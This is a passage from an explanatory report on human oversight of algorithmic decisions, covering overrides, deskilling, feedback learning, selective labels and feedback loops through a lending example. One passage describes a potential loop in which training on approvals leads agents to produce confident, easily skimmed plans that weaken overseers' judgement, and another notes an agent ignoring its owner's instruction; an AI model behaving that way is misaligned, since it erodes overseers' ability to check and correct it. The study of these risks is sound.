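Good and poor judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Angelova and colleagues infer that the two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the poor judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Poor judges also gave too much weight to weak predictors of misconduct, such as an out-of-state address.

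Extra information improves a reviewer's decision only if it is relevant to the outcome. A loan reviewer who phones an applicant about a gap in their income may learn something useful, but one who judges the applicant by their accent adds noise or prejudice.

A reviewer also needs to know where the system goes wrong, which a general accuracy figure doesn't show. The radiologists received performance figures and fifty worked examples before they started, and still misjudged when to rely on the AI. The lender could tell its reviewers something more specific, for instance that the system often misreads the payslips of people with two jobs.

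Feedback on outcomes could help reviewers learn this, but single cases can mislead. The poorly performing judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, and their decisions became no more accurate. Loan reviewers who hear about one very large default would probably become harsher in a similar way.

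A regular tally of each reviewer's right and wrong overrides would be more informative, but it would have to cover many cases. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, and most estimates for individual judges were still too imprecise to rely on. These studies also did not test whether such a tally makes people better at overriding.

Practice probably also matters. The hotline workers had learned to make decisions from the records before the score existed, and they kept their access to those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts contributed to the workers' success. But good judges had about as many years of experience as poor ones, so practice without useful feedback may not be enough.

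Even someone skilled at overriding may follow bad advice to avoid blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This result is consistent with recommendations changing how much blame a judge risks. If things go wrong, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the algorithm, while one who released someone against it bears the blame alone.

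Public scrutiny doesn't seem to make overrides better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

### Losing the skill to override

The hotline workers' success may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who have never made these decisions without the score would catch its errors equally well. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI while learning a task may never develop the expertise they need to take over when the AI fails.

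The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

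Critics replied that the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. The centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

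If the catch rate of the lender's reviewers fell by the same proportion, from 60% to about 47%, full review would correct 95 wrong decisions and spoil 98 right ones, a net loss of three. Selective review would still have a net gain of about 80.

An overseer needs some ability to reach the answer independently in order to judge whether the system is wrong. Some loss of skill can therefore weaken oversight, even though it would be harmless for people who never need to work without the machine.

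### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. They allow government agencies to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. According to Laux's summary of Green's survey of the evidence, people mostly can't perform the oversight they are assigned. Green concludes that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them, and shift responsibility from those who chose the system to the person overseeing it.

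This argument still applies when overrides meet the net-benefit condition. Suppose the lender's system got half of its decisions wrong. Reviewers who examined all 10,000 would correct 3,000 errors and reverse 50 right decisions, a large net benefit. But 2,050 applicants a day would still get the wrong decision, and the lender shouldn't be using such a system.

Green's case is weakest on how far the evidence about people generalises. Laux notes that researchers still dispute this, and the Allegheny study is a counterexample. But Green doesn't need to show that people always fail. If the law accepts a human overseer without requiring evidence that that particular overseer reduces errors, it will approve both good and bad arrangements.

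Green proposes moving the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a say before the agency went ahead. Laux also focuses on institutional design, but assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes six principles borrowed from democratic government: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

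At the lender, these principles might mean that reviewers give reasons, nobody keeps the job indefinitely, two people decide the largest cases, and an outside body can examine the records. Laux intends them mainly for public institutions and doesn't claim that they guarantee safe systems. They would make poor oversight easier to discover, but Green's demand for evidence before deployment goes further, because it could stop a bad system from reaching applicants.

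Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only purpose of oversight. Laux lists legitimacy, accountability, dignity and autonomy among its other purposes. A refused applicant may reasonably want someone to hear their side and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine.

This is a good reason to involve people, but a reviewer who never meets the applicant and approves a case in seconds provides none of these things. The EDPS warns organisations not to use a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. To be accountable, the lender has to answer for choosing the system as well as for what its reviewers do.

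Contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, doesn't require reviewing every case. At a 1% error rate, full review would leave 39 more applicants a day with wrong decisions than no review at all, even though most applicants never asked for a hearing. Reviewing only appeals can avoid much of that harm. If 50 refused applicants appealed each day and 20 of them had a good case, reviewers with their usual skill would correct 12 refusals and almost never overturn a correct one, in about four hours of work. They might correct more, because applicants who appeal can provide documents that the system didn't have.

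## Feedback learning: how human corrections change later decisions

A reviewer who reverses a wrongful refusal helps one applicant, but the system will go on refusing similar applicants until somebody uses the correction to change it.

### One correction, from the screen to the next version

A nurse with two part-time jobs earns 2,100 euros a month. The lender's system reads only her first payslip, calculates her income as 1,200 euros and recommends refusing her a loan. The alarm flags the case, and a reviewer finds the second payslip and grants the loan.

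To capture the correction, the lender's log has to keep both the system's proposal and the reviewer's decision. If it kept only the final decision, developers would see that the loan was granted but not that the system had proposed refusing it. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) analysed the legal duties around an AI system that sorts prostate scans. They suggest that hospitals add a few structured fields to their existing records: the AI's output, whether anyone overrode it, and a brief reason.

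The reason matters because reviewers change decisions for very different causes. A short code from a fixed list is enough to separate them.

| Reason code | What it implies about the system | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Income misread | The model received the wrong facts | Repair the software that reads documents |
| New document arrived | The proposal may have been right on the old file | Don't count it as an error |
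| Exception to policy | The system followed the policy | Ask whether the policy should change |
| Risk misjudged | The facts were right and the conclusion wrong | Retrain the model |

The nurse's case belongs in the first row. Retraining the model on her case would wrongly teach it that people who earn 1,200 euros can afford her loan. Gaube and colleagues similarly point out that an intervention may have to change the data pipeline as well as the model.

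The next step is to check the reviewers' corrections. Reviewers of flagged cases make about 113 a day, of which about 5 are mistakes. A second person would need more than nine hours to check every correction, so the lender might check a sample, plus every correction that would lead to a new rule. When two reviewers treat the same kind of case differently, someone responsible for lending policy has to choose between their decisions before developers use either one.

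The developers then make the change and test it on cases they have kept out of training. The lender's auditors already re-examine 500 random decisions a day, so 20 working days give 10,000 cases with reliable answers, including about 200 that the old version got wrong. Suppose the new version fixes 60 of those errors and makes 20 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, the 80 changed results would split about 40 to 40, and chance would typically shift that by four or five. A split of 60 to 20 is therefore strong evidence of improvement. A single day's audit would give a split of about 3 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The developers should also check who the 20 new errors affect, because if most of them are pensioners, the lender has moved the problem from one group to another.

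A careful lender releases the new version gradually. It might let the new version decide 500 applications a day for five days and have the auditors check every decision. A version only as accurate as the old one would make about 50 errors in those 2,500 decisions, so the lender could commit beforehand to rolling back if the auditors find more than 65. Rolling back is quick if the lender has kept the old model with its rules and settings, but it doesn't correct letters already sent.

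Shojaei and colleagues also recommend that hospitals record who approved a changed threshold, what they checked, and whether they added temporary safeguards. They advise against local fixes while a serious incident is under investigation. A repair could remove the evidence of what went wrong.

### Thresholds, rules and retraining

The smallest change is to move a threshold. Suppose the system grants a loan when it estimates at least a 90% chance of repayment, and reviewers keep granting loans that it scored at 88% or 89%. The lender could lower the threshold to 88%, but the system would then also grant every other application scored between 88% and 90%, including those that no reviewer has seen. The lower threshold would not help the nurse if the wrong income had put her score at 70%.

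A rule can be more precise. "Add up all payslips for the same month" solves the nurse's problem immediately, and anyone at the lender can read it and object to it. But if an applicant sends a payslip and then a corrected copy, the system would count the same salary twice. Each rule tends to need exceptions, and after some years nobody may know how they all interact.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a stored instruction, which is text that the software supplies with every request. Developers can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. The model may still fail to follow it, as the OpenClaw agent failed to follow its owner's instruction about her emails.

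Retraining goes further by changing the model itself. The lender adds corrected cases to a set of labelled examples, and a learning program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit that set. One correction among a million old examples has almost no effect, but twenty days of corrections come to about 2,260, and developers can give them extra weight. The model may then learn a pattern that no reviewer has described, but retraining can also change decisions about people whose cases nobody meant to affect. The corrections are an unrepresentative sample because they come only from cases that a reviewer opened.

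### Why corrections teach more than demonstrations

An AI agent that works through many steps needs examples of how to recover from mistakes. Suppose the lender trains one to handle an application in 20 steps, such as requesting documents, comparing them and filling in forms. Recordings of experienced staff would provide few examples of recovery, because experienced staff rarely make mistakes such as requesting the wrong document.

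Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how much this can matter. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, as long as it is in situations like those in the recordings. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong as well. The expected number of wrong steps can then be as high as

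0.01 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2.1.

If the agent could recover, it would be about 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Doubling the task length roughly quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second, so the gap widens for longer tasks.

Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples:

1. Train the agent on demonstrations.
2. Let it act, and record the situations it gets into.
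3. Ask an expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

In a car-racing game, an agent that learned only from demonstrations kept falling off the track, no matter how many demonstrations it received. After 15 rounds of DAgger, it no longer fell off. DAgger's guarantee depends on mistakes being recoverable and on an expert who can say what to do in strange situations. Step 2 also lets a half-trained agent act, so the lender should run the agent on invented applicants.

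The lender's existing system decides each application separately, and one mistake doesn't lead to another, so it gains less from DAgger than an agent would.

### Learning from preferences

Some outputs have no single correct version. If the lender uses a language model to write refusal letters, a reviewer may find it hard to write the ideal letter or to give one a mark out of ten, but easy to say which of two is clearer and kinder. Preference learning turns such choices into a numerical score, called a reward.

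The usual formula comes from Bradley and Terry's *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* (1952). If letters a and b have rewards r_a and r_b, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b))).

When two letters have equal rewards, the predicted preference for each is 50%. If people prefer letter a 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Twice that difference gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% preference. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change these preferences, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

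Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the reward of any letter. For each comparison, training reduces a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.29 if that probability was 75% and 1.39 if it was 25%. The developers then train the letter-writing model to produce letters with high predicted rewards. They usually add another penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour, because the reward model's predictions are unreliable for letters unlike any that people compared.

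The formula treats all reviewers as sharing one scale. If half of them strongly prefer short letters and the other half long ones, it sets the difference in reward to zero, just as it would if nobody cared about length. The lender would have to find the disagreement some other way and decide whose preference to follow.

Early results showed that a system could learn a behavior from a modest amount of human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone having to define a good backflip. They used about 900 comparisons of short video clips, which a person made in less than an hour.

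Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to the original with 175 billion. The training aimed to produce answers that people preferred, so these results are weaker evidence of whether the answers were right. However, on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the trained models made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for the original.

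### Learning when to pass a case to a person

Corrections can also change who decides. A system that learns to defer either answers a case itself or passes it to a person, and it learns from past cases which choice gives better results.

The lender's selective review already sends reviewers the cases the system is most likely to get wrong. Learning to defer also estimates where reviewers do better than the system. Suppose that reviewers find some cases much easier than others, which the lender's usual figures don't assume. Among 100 applicants with two jobs, the system gets 10 wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. Among 100 applicants with almost no credit history, it gets 20 wrong and reviewers catch 10%. After subtracting the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, review adds about 8 correct decisions in the first group and about 1 in the second. A rule based only on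 the system's uncertainty would send reviewers the second group, where they can improve very few decisions.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a system of this kind on past British breast screening records in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. It produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and it would have reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the test used past decisions, it could not show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the scans the system passed to them.

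To learn this, a system needs cases with its own answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. Reviewers should answer without seeing the system's answer, or the data will overstate how often the two agree. The estimates also go out of date as staff change and reviewers gain or lose skill.

### What eight tutors experienced

These methods assume that people can give consistent feedback for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who gave such feedback as part of their job. For three months, 159 students discussed statistics exercises with an AI assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

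The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before they affected students, so the research team applied them only once, in week nine. The team revised the assistant's stored instructions to address the recurring complaints, mainly by having the assistant explain the context more briefly and give away less in its hints.

In a workshop after six weeks, seven of the eight tutors were unsure what effect their comments had, and one said they "don't know whether it helps." At least one tutor noticed the week-nine change, but all eight still raised the problem in a second workshop at the end. The tutors found the work repetitive and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings. Several thought the repetition would be easier to bear if their comments had a greater effect on the assistant.

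According to questionnaires, the sense of mastery rose between the workshops for all but one of the tutors. This increase can't be attributed to the revised instructions alone, because the team introduced five new interface features at the same time. One gave tutors comments on their feedback, and another let them choose which conversations to read.

The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves. One realised they had criticised something in one chat and then seen it "as the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface could not solve this, because nobody had decided how the assistant ought to behave. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but somebody in charge of the course has to set the standard. Averaging the comments would not avoid that decision, because choosing how to combine conflicting views means deciding whose views count.

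The study measured the tutors' experience of the work and did not test whether the assistant's answers improved. With eight tutors and about three weeks on the new interface, it was too small and short to establish how common these problems are. It does identify two practical requirements that a lender could easily overlook: reviewers need a written standard before they start, and they need to hear what happened to their corrections. To reduce repetition, the tutors sensibly suggested grouping similar conversations so that one comment covers them all.

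### Continuous or scheduled updates

The tutors waited until week nine for one update, whereas Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, releases new versions of its model several times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes this model, which suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next.

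Its post illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for making none. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to stay silent when p is below 25%. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) suggests that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. These are the company's own figures, and they measure acceptance, not the quality of the code.

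Cursor gets its feedback within seconds, and a programmer can usually reject a bad suggestion at a glance. The lender may wait a year to learn that a loan has gone bad, and a wrongful refusal does serious harm. Continuous updating would also make the lender's tests ineffective. If the model changed every two hours, five days of audits would mix the errors of dozens of versions, and the lender wouldn't know which one to restore.

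The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed a compromise. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell an AI device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their possible effects. In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, the section on methods covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

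The regulator thus judges the process of change before it knows the result. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* contrasts this with the traditional approach, in which the regulator approves a device once and assumes that it will stay the same. Even with these plans available, as of November 2024 the FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI devices, which keep learning by themselves, according to an agency official cited by Healthcare Dive. Most manufacturers did not use the plans at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices for 2024, of which 28 had a plan.

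Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring from CT scans, has had such an update. The first version used only the scan. The second adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and passes the case to the first version when that information is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data.

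| | First version | Second version | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan had specified beforehand that the new version must not be worse by 10 points or more, and it passed easily. However, both intervals include zero, so the test doesn't establish that the update improved the software. Employees of the manufacturer also co-wrote the paper. Testing on the same patients makes the comparison precise, but a test set becomes less useful each time developers see results from it, because they may come to favour changes that happen to suit those patients.

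The Fibresolve update came from the developers' ideas and new inputs, not from doctors' corrections, so it is evidence about controlling updates rather than about feedback. A lender could still use the same procedure. Its plan might allow monthly retraining on confirmed corrections and require fresh approval for new kinds of data, such as postcodes. The lender would need a much tighter margin, though, because a loss of 10 percentage points would raise its error rate from 2% to 12%.

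### Is feedback oversight or training?

Gaube and colleagues treat retraining as part of systemic oversight. On a stricter view, a person who can't affect a live decision isn't exercising oversight, and someone labelling examples is helping to build the next product, as a supplier would. Two cases from Baum and Laux make this view attractive. Computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels the examples a learning system flags as least certain and for a manager who can override a hiring recommendation, although the two have very different influence over what happens to an applicant.

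But Baum and Laux count corrections that affect only later decisions as corrective involvement, so they don't draw the strict conclusion. They also require an overseer to have systematic preparation and be in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. The annotator doesn't meet these requirements because they see isolated examples and have no say in what happens next. An analyst at the lender meets them if they can see that the system keeps refusing people with two jobs and can order a repair.

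This is the better place to draw the line, because the strict view would count reversing one of those refusals as oversight but not the repair that prevents the next hundred. The strict view is right, however, that retraining does nothing for people whom the old version has already refused, so the lender can't offer them feedback learning in place of someone with the power to override the decision.

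The tutors fall between the annotator and the analyst. They read whole conversations and looked for faults, but other people decided whether their comments reached the assistant. Faas and colleagues class this work as delayed oversight, though they acknowledge that the tutors' causal power was limited to a single change. The tutors and the teaching team could oversee the assistant together, because the tutors saw the faults and the team could act on them. The lender's reviewers are in the same position as the tutors whenever they enter a reason code. If nobody reads the codes, the reviewers still oversee the decisions in front of them, but not the system's later ones.

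## How feedback can distort later decisions

Corrections improve a system only if most of them are right and they come from cases like those it will decide next. One of these conditions often fails because the system influences which cases people check, which outcomes they see and what they think of its work. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from, and that data can make its mistakes look correct.

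### When reviewers' mistakes become labels

A label is the answer marked as correct in a training example. If the lender stores its reviewers' decisions as labels, it also stores their mistakes as correct answers.

| | Full review | Flagged cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that reviewers change | 218 | 113 |
| Mistaken changes | 98 (45%) | 5 (4%) |
| Decisions that reviewers approve | 9,782 | 557 |
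| Errors among the approved decisions | 80 (0.8%) | 72 (13%) |

Under full review, the changes are unreliable and the approvals are fairly safe. The reverse is true for flagged cases. A developer who trains only on changed decisions, because they seem the most instructive, would therefore get good data from flagged cases and very poor data from full review. Full review of 10,000 cases takes 833 hours and leaves 178 wrong labels, an error rate of 1.8%, which is hardly better than the system's own 2%.

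Reviewers' scattered mistakes do less damage than consistent ones. Suppose 100 applicants have nearly identical files and the system wrongly refuses them all. If reviewers correct 60 of these refusals, most of the labels are right, and the next version will probably learn to grant such loans. If reviewers struggle to spot this kind of error and correct only 10, the other 90 labels still mark refusal as the right decision, and retraining strengthens the error. The lender can't tell from its average catch rate which of these will happen.

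Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could make weak oversight weaker. Developers often train language models on human feedback and judge agents by how often users approve of their work. A tired overseer may approve a poor plan that an alert one would reject, because the explanation reads fluently. If developers count every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. Such summaries and plans make careful judgement harder for the next overseer. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as potential. They support its separate links with research but don't demonstrate the whole loop in a working system.

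Some researchers suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseers tire. They would also use approvals for training only if someone audits them against an independent measure of oversight quality. Both proposals require data on how people work, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting it is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes.

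The lender's auditors already give it an independent measure, as long as they see neither the system's decision nor the reviewer's. If an audit costs as much as a review, 500 audits a day cost 2,500 euros, about three-quarters of the cost of reviewing the flagged cases. They find only about 10 errors a day, compared with the 108 that reviewers of flagged cases correct, so audits are too slow to be the main source of training examples. They are best used to measure how often each kind of label is wrong, so that developers can drop the unreliable kinds or give them less weight.

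### Outcomes that the lender never sees

Repayment records could expose some of the reviewers' mistakes, but they exist only for loans the lender granted. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair a lending algorithm was for all applicants.

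Suppose the lender grants 6,000 loans a day and refuses 4,000, and its 200 errors are 100 bad loans and 100 wrongful refusals. Only the bad loans appear in its records. If it retrains the system on those records, the next version may become more cautious, with 40 bad loans and 200 wrongful refusals. Recorded errors would fall by 60%, even though total errors had risen from 200 to 240.

The lender can't simply calculate what the refused applicants would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only under two assumptions. Applicants whose outcomes are visible must be no different from other applicants with the same recorded information, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of having a visible outcome. Without such assumptions, the data may give only a range. If 5,900 of the 6,000 borrowers repay, the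 share of all 10,000 applicants who would have repaid is between 59%, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and 99%, if all of them would have.

Human overrides tend to break the first assumption. Suppose a reviewer calls applicants who have a gap in their income and approves loans only for those with a convincing explanation. Most of these borrowers repay. Because their explanations aren't recorded, the next version of the system learns to treat all applicants with income gaps as good borrowers, including those without a convincing explanation.

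The second assumption fails whenever the lender refuses every applicant of a certain kind, because it then has no outcomes for them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample often fail here even if the data include every relevant factor. They propose using cases that experts judge consistently. This could fill some of the gaps, but consistent experts may share a prejudice.

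Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes with a model. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this as an alternative to measuring fairness only among accepted applicants. But if the model was trained only on past borrowers, its predictions are least reliable for people unlike them. Comparing refusal rates between groups avoids this problem because it doesn't require outcomes.

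*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses a mathematical model to show that a prejudiced decision-maker can produce an algorithm that favours the group they are prejudiced against. This can happen when outcomes are recorded only for the people selected, a problem known as selective labels. If a hiring manager holds Black applicants to a higher standard, the few who are hired will be unusually good workers. An algorithm trained on their performance then predicts high productivity for Black applicants and favours them. The result depends on the manager seeing qualities that the data leave out. An algorithm trained to copy the manager's decisions would instead learn the prejudice, so the employer needs to know whether its labels record decisions or outcomes.

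Differences between reviewers can help estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences much as the bail study used those between strict and lenient judges. The paper calls the conditions for an exact answer overly strong, and the method gives no information about applicants whom every reviewer refuses.

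A lender can find out whether the applicants it refuses would repay only by granting some of them loans at random. Suppose it lends 500 euros to each of 20 people chosen by lot from the day's 4,000 refused applicants. Each applicant had a 1 in 200 chance of being chosen, so each outcome stands for 200 people. This method, called reweighting, gives more weight to examples that had less chance of getting into the data. If three of the 20 default, the lender estimates that 600 of the 4,000 would have defaulted.

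One day's estimate is nearly useless, because chance typically moves it by more than 300 in either direction. After 100 days, the lender has 2,000 such loans and knows the default rate to within about one percentage point. If 15% of the loans default, the lender loses up to 1,500 euros a day, and it has to wait until the loans fall due. Defaulting also harms the borrowers, so the lender should keep these loans small. It has no reason to refuse anyone at random, since a refusal produces no repayment record.

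### Finding errors where people look for them

People also find more of what they are looking for in the places they visit most. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a simple model of software that sends police where past records show crime.

An urn holds one ball for each crime on record in neighbourhoods A and B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood it stands for. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball for that neighbourhood goes into the urn. Suppose the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, the urn starts with one ball for each, and, to keep the example short, every patrol discovers a crime. One run might begin like this:

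| Day | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of patrolling A | Where the officer goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | A |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | |

Half of all runs produce a result like this, with the first three patrols going to the same neighbourhood. Every crime in the records happened, but the records are lopsided because nobody has looked in B. More patrols don't correct this. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles, but from this starting point it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

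Feedback can greatly exaggerate a small real difference between areas. If patrols discover crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% in area B, B should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the model it eventually gets all of them. The model assigns patrols by drawing balls from an urn. When the urn holds equal numbers of balls for A and B, B receives 11 of every 21 new ones on average. This makes patrols in B more likely, which adds more balls for B.

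Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California, comparing two areas with 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of the police, but the simulation sent it 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. These simulations show how a feedback loop can arise, but they don't measure what any police force did. They also make the favorable assumption that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

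The lender could create the same loop with its alarm. If reviewers look only at flagged cases and the lender retrains the alarm on the errors they find, the alarm will get better at finding the kinds of errors it already catches. The 20 wrong decisions a day that it misses will either be left out of its training data or be included there, labelled as decisions that needed no review.

The remedy in the policing model is to discard records from each neighbourhood in proportion to how often the police go there. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and the rest go to B, and patrols in both discover crime 10% of the time. The police record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If they discard 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, they keep nine from each, which matches the equal crime rates, but they lose 82 of the 100 records. Reweighting would keep them all, but each record from B would then count nine times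 as much as one from A, so a week with unusually many or few recorded crimes in B could change the result.

The lender's random audits serve this purpose. Each unflagged decision has a 5% chance of being audited, so developers should count each error that auditors find among these decisions 20 times when they retrain the alarm.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A lender that considers someone risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

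Suppose some borrowers have a 10% risk of default at the lender's ordinary rate. The lender charges them extra interest based on the risk its model predicts, and that interest raises their risk of default by half the predicted figure. If the model predicts 10%, then 15% default. The lender retrains the model, which now predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predictions rise to 17.5%, then 18.75%, and approach 20%, where the predicted and actual default rates would match. But if the extra interest added 1.1 times the predicted risk, the predictions would rise from 10% to 21%, then 33%, and continue towards 100%.

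Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model: the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is the average distance one would have to move the old data to turn them into the new.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises. A high γ means that the penalty rises steeply on either side of the best model.
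- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1 to guarantee that the distance shrinks. Here ε is 0.5, and the distance from 20% halves each round, from 10 percentage points to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25.

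When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If a traffic app predicts an empty road, drivers may fill it. The next version predicts a jam, drivers stay away, and the version after that predicts an empty road again.

A stable model isn't necessarily good. At 20%, the lender's predictions are perfectly accurate, but its own pricing causes half of the defaults. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under further conditions, a stable model is close to the one with the lowest prediction error, but both models may still be bad for borrowers. The condition also assumes that the loss has a single well-defined minimum, which is generally not true for neural networks, and a lender rarely knows its ε.

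*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result, proving convergence for any method that learns continuously and whose average loss comes to match that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its main title with the 2020 paper, describes a result showing that generative models retrained on their own output settle if generated data make up a small enough part of the training set. With too much generated text, a model can lose part of the variety in its original data, an effect known as model collapse, according to research cited in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026).

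To find out how much its pricing contributes to defaults, the lender needs a comparison group whose rates don't depend on predicted risk. It could choose 120 of its 6,000 daily borrowers at random and charge them all the ordinary rate. If high-risk borrowers in this group default much less often than similar borrowers who pay more, the predictions are partly self-fulfilling. The lender would give up some interest, and some low-risk borrowers would miss a discount.

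### When a successful warning looks like an error

Predictions in medicine often help to prevent the predicted event, rather than bring it about as in the lending example. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. When the treatment works, the predicted event doesn't happen, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

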